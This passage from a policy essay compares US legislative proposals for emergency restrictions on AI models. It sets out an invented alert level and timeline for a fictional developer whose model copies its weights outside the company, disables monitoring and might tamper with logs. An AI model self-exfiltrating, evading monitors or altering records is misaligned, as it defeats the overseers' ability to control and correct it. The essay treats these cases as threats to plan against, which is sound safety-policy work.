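The court would not have to defer to Commerce or the evaluators, and it would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes a critic who points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available, so the draft requires only half of the comparison McKenna wanted.

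It would be better to let an emergency order take effect at once and have a judge review it within days than to require a hearing first, which would use up the hours in which a short restriction does most good. The order would expire unless the government could justify it. There is a good case for court review because an administration could use an emergency power against a company it disliked. The June export controls cut off far more people than Commerce had aimed at, and Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, describes it as a catch that the Trump administration would decide when to use the kill switch.

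Critics say the draft's wording on overriding state laws would also stop state courts from suspending a dangerous model, and Anthropic has said it will revise that wording. Hashim notes that both the draft and the FRONTIER Act would override state laws such as California's SB 53, so either could remove an existing reporting duty while creating a federal power.

| Proposal | Requirements it meets, at least in part | Main obstacle to a pre-agreed link |
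|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues; RAND's reports | Suggestions for the menu; practice for senior officials | Research gives nobody legal authority |
| Risk Evaluation Act | An outside evaluator with power over deployment | It concentrates on the period before deployment |
| FRONTIER Act | Named official, legal authority, standing down | Commerce must assess each case before acting |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Named official, legal authority, menu, part of the harm estimate | Three departments confer first; no completion times, exercises or expiry |
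| Anthropic's draft | Named recipient, part of the harm estimate | A court must agree before the government can block a model |

### A specimen alert level

Marlow is an invented AI developer, and Level 3 is an invented alert level. A developer declares Level 3 when a model has copied its own weights or disabled its monitoring without permission, outside a test, and staff also cannot account for every running copy within 15 minutes. The first condition corresponds to core damage in a nuclear General Emergency, and the second to possible loss of containment.

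Neither condition depends on a test of the model's capabilities, because such tests are too unreliable to trigger an automatic step. A developer's logs can show that a model copied a file, but a capable model might tamper with them, so Level 3 should also apply if logs go missing and staff cannot explain why.

Suppose Marlow sells access to the model, and that the model copies itself to a computer outside the company one afternoon.

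| Time | Step | Who acts | Legal basis | What does not exist today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Notice the copying and start checking for running copies | Marlow's duty team | Marlow's control of its own systems | A trigger that all developers share |
| 14:15 | Declare Level 3, stop the model's internal work, save its weights and logs | Marlow's shift leader | The same | A legal duty to declare |
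| 14:30 | Notify a federal duty officer and recommend a restriction | Marlow | None at this speed; SB 53 usually allows 15 days | The duty officer and the duty to recommend |
| 15:00 | Order Marlow to move customers to an earlier version and then shut the model down, for up to 72 hours | The duty officer, for the Secretary of Commerce | None specific to this; the FRONTIER Act would allow a provisional order | The power, and permission for a duty officer to use it |
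| 15:15 | Warn customers, starting with hospitals and power companies | Marlow | None specific to this; the Kill Switch Act would require notice | A list of essential customers |
| 15:30 | Tell the public what happened and who needs to do anything | Commerce | Agencies can already make statements | An agreed message |
| 17:00 | Finish moving customers and shut the model down | Marlow | The 15:00 order | A completion time tested in exercises |
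| 15:00, three days later | End the order, or renew it with written reasons | The Secretary of Commerce | None; FRONTIER Act orders would last longer | The 72-hour limit |

The officer could issue the 15:00 order quickly because it would come from a prepared list, and the officer would only have to confirm that the declaration was genuine. The officer could also refuse to issue it, for example if Marlow had found every copy by 14:50. In that case, Marlow would downgrade the alert and send a report, and customers would not notice anything.

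The copy outside Marlow is harder to deal with. If it is on an American cloud company's computers, an advance agreement could let the company isolate the machine at 14:30. If the company refused, officials would need power over computer hosts, but the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are aimed at developers. If the machine is abroad, the US would have to ask another government for help.

If the model were unreleased, Marlow could skip the steps involving customers, and the order would be much less disruptive. Officials could then justify acting on weaker evidence.

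If only California's law applied and no one's life was in imminent danger, Marlow's report could arrive 12 days after this order expired. A 15-day report is still useful for learning what went wrong.

### Objections to the comparison

The nuclear emergency planning zone has no direct AI equivalent, because distance can protect people from a reactor but not from a cyberattack or an engineered virus. But the zone's purpose is to tell planners whom to prepare, and a list can do that too. For a runaway model, the list would cover the places where it runs and the customers who depend on it. For a flaw in encryption, it would cover the networks that use the flawed method.

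This reply is weaker once a developer has published a model's weights. Anyone may have a copy, so officials cannot shut down every one, and the only useful actions left are defensive, such as fixing software or screening orders for dangerous biological material. An alert level for such a model should not commit officials to a shutdown.

Sometimes nobody will know the right action. Nuclear engineers understand how a core melts much better than anyone understands why a model deceives its developer. But officials can choose a first step without a full explanation. The early evacuations at Fukushima largely worked without useful radiation readings. For many kinds of loss of control, pausing the model and saving its logs is a reasonable first step because it gives people time to investigate. For a warning about mathematics, a pause would mostly limit further discoveries, so officials should write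 a separate procedure for it. Some alarms will fit no procedure, and officials should keep the named official and the legal authority ready for those.

Automatic consequences give companies a reason to stay quiet. A firm in the middle of a product launch would very likely look for a reading of the trigger that let it avoid a shutdown.

Nuclear operators face the same temptation, but regulators inspect their plants. AI regulators would need access to developers' logs. Employees who report a missed declaration would need protection, and outsiders would need a way to raise an alarm, as Amazon's researchers in effect did in June.

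The proposed fines may be too small to deter the largest developers. Under the Kill Switch Act, a developer that failed to report an incident could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an order up to $20 million. The smallest company covered would have $500 million a year in revenue from the technology, or about $1.4 million a day, so either fine would hurt. A company with $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and might lose less by paying the fine than by obeying. The threat of prison would probably deter executives more than fines would. PolicyRisk reports that under the FRONTIER Act, whose civil penalties have a similar weakness, people who wilfully violated an emergency order could face up to ten years in prison.

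A company would also have much less reason to hide a problem if the first step after a declaration were mild, such as a pause in internal work and a phone call, than if every declaration led to a public shutdown.

False alarms will happen and will cost money, so officials need to know how likely a real emergency must be to justify acting. As a rough calculation, suppose that shutting a model down for 72 hours costs the company and its customers $60 million, and that in a real emergency this would prevent half of a $1 billion loss. The shutdown is worth ordering if the chance of a real emergency is above 12 percent, because 12 percent of $500 million is $60 million. If a two-hour pause costs $2 million and would prevent a tenth of the loss, it is worth ordering when that chance is above 2 percent.

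These figures are invented and leave out deaths, but they support starting with a short pause and requiring better evidence for a longer one. Repeated false alarms may also lead customers and officials to stop taking declarations seriously. Publishing the reasons afterwards, where security allows, would help limit this.

The system would not cover foreign developers, so less careful competitors abroad might carry on while American companies were restricted. Anthropic had the same worry about pausing alone. This is a serious argument against a long, open-ended halt, but a much weaker one against a three-day order for a particular model that has escaped its developer's control, since the developer would gain little by leaving it running.

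China is also planning for AI emergencies. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), it classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and one of its technical standards committees issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025. Even if the US and China both have plans, neither would necessarily warn the other. They could start with a modest step, such as naming the offices that would exchange urgent warnings about a model that had spread across borders. If a Chinese company's model found a flaw in hospital software, American officials could not order the company to stop, but they could still use the same prepared warnings to get hospitals to install a fix.
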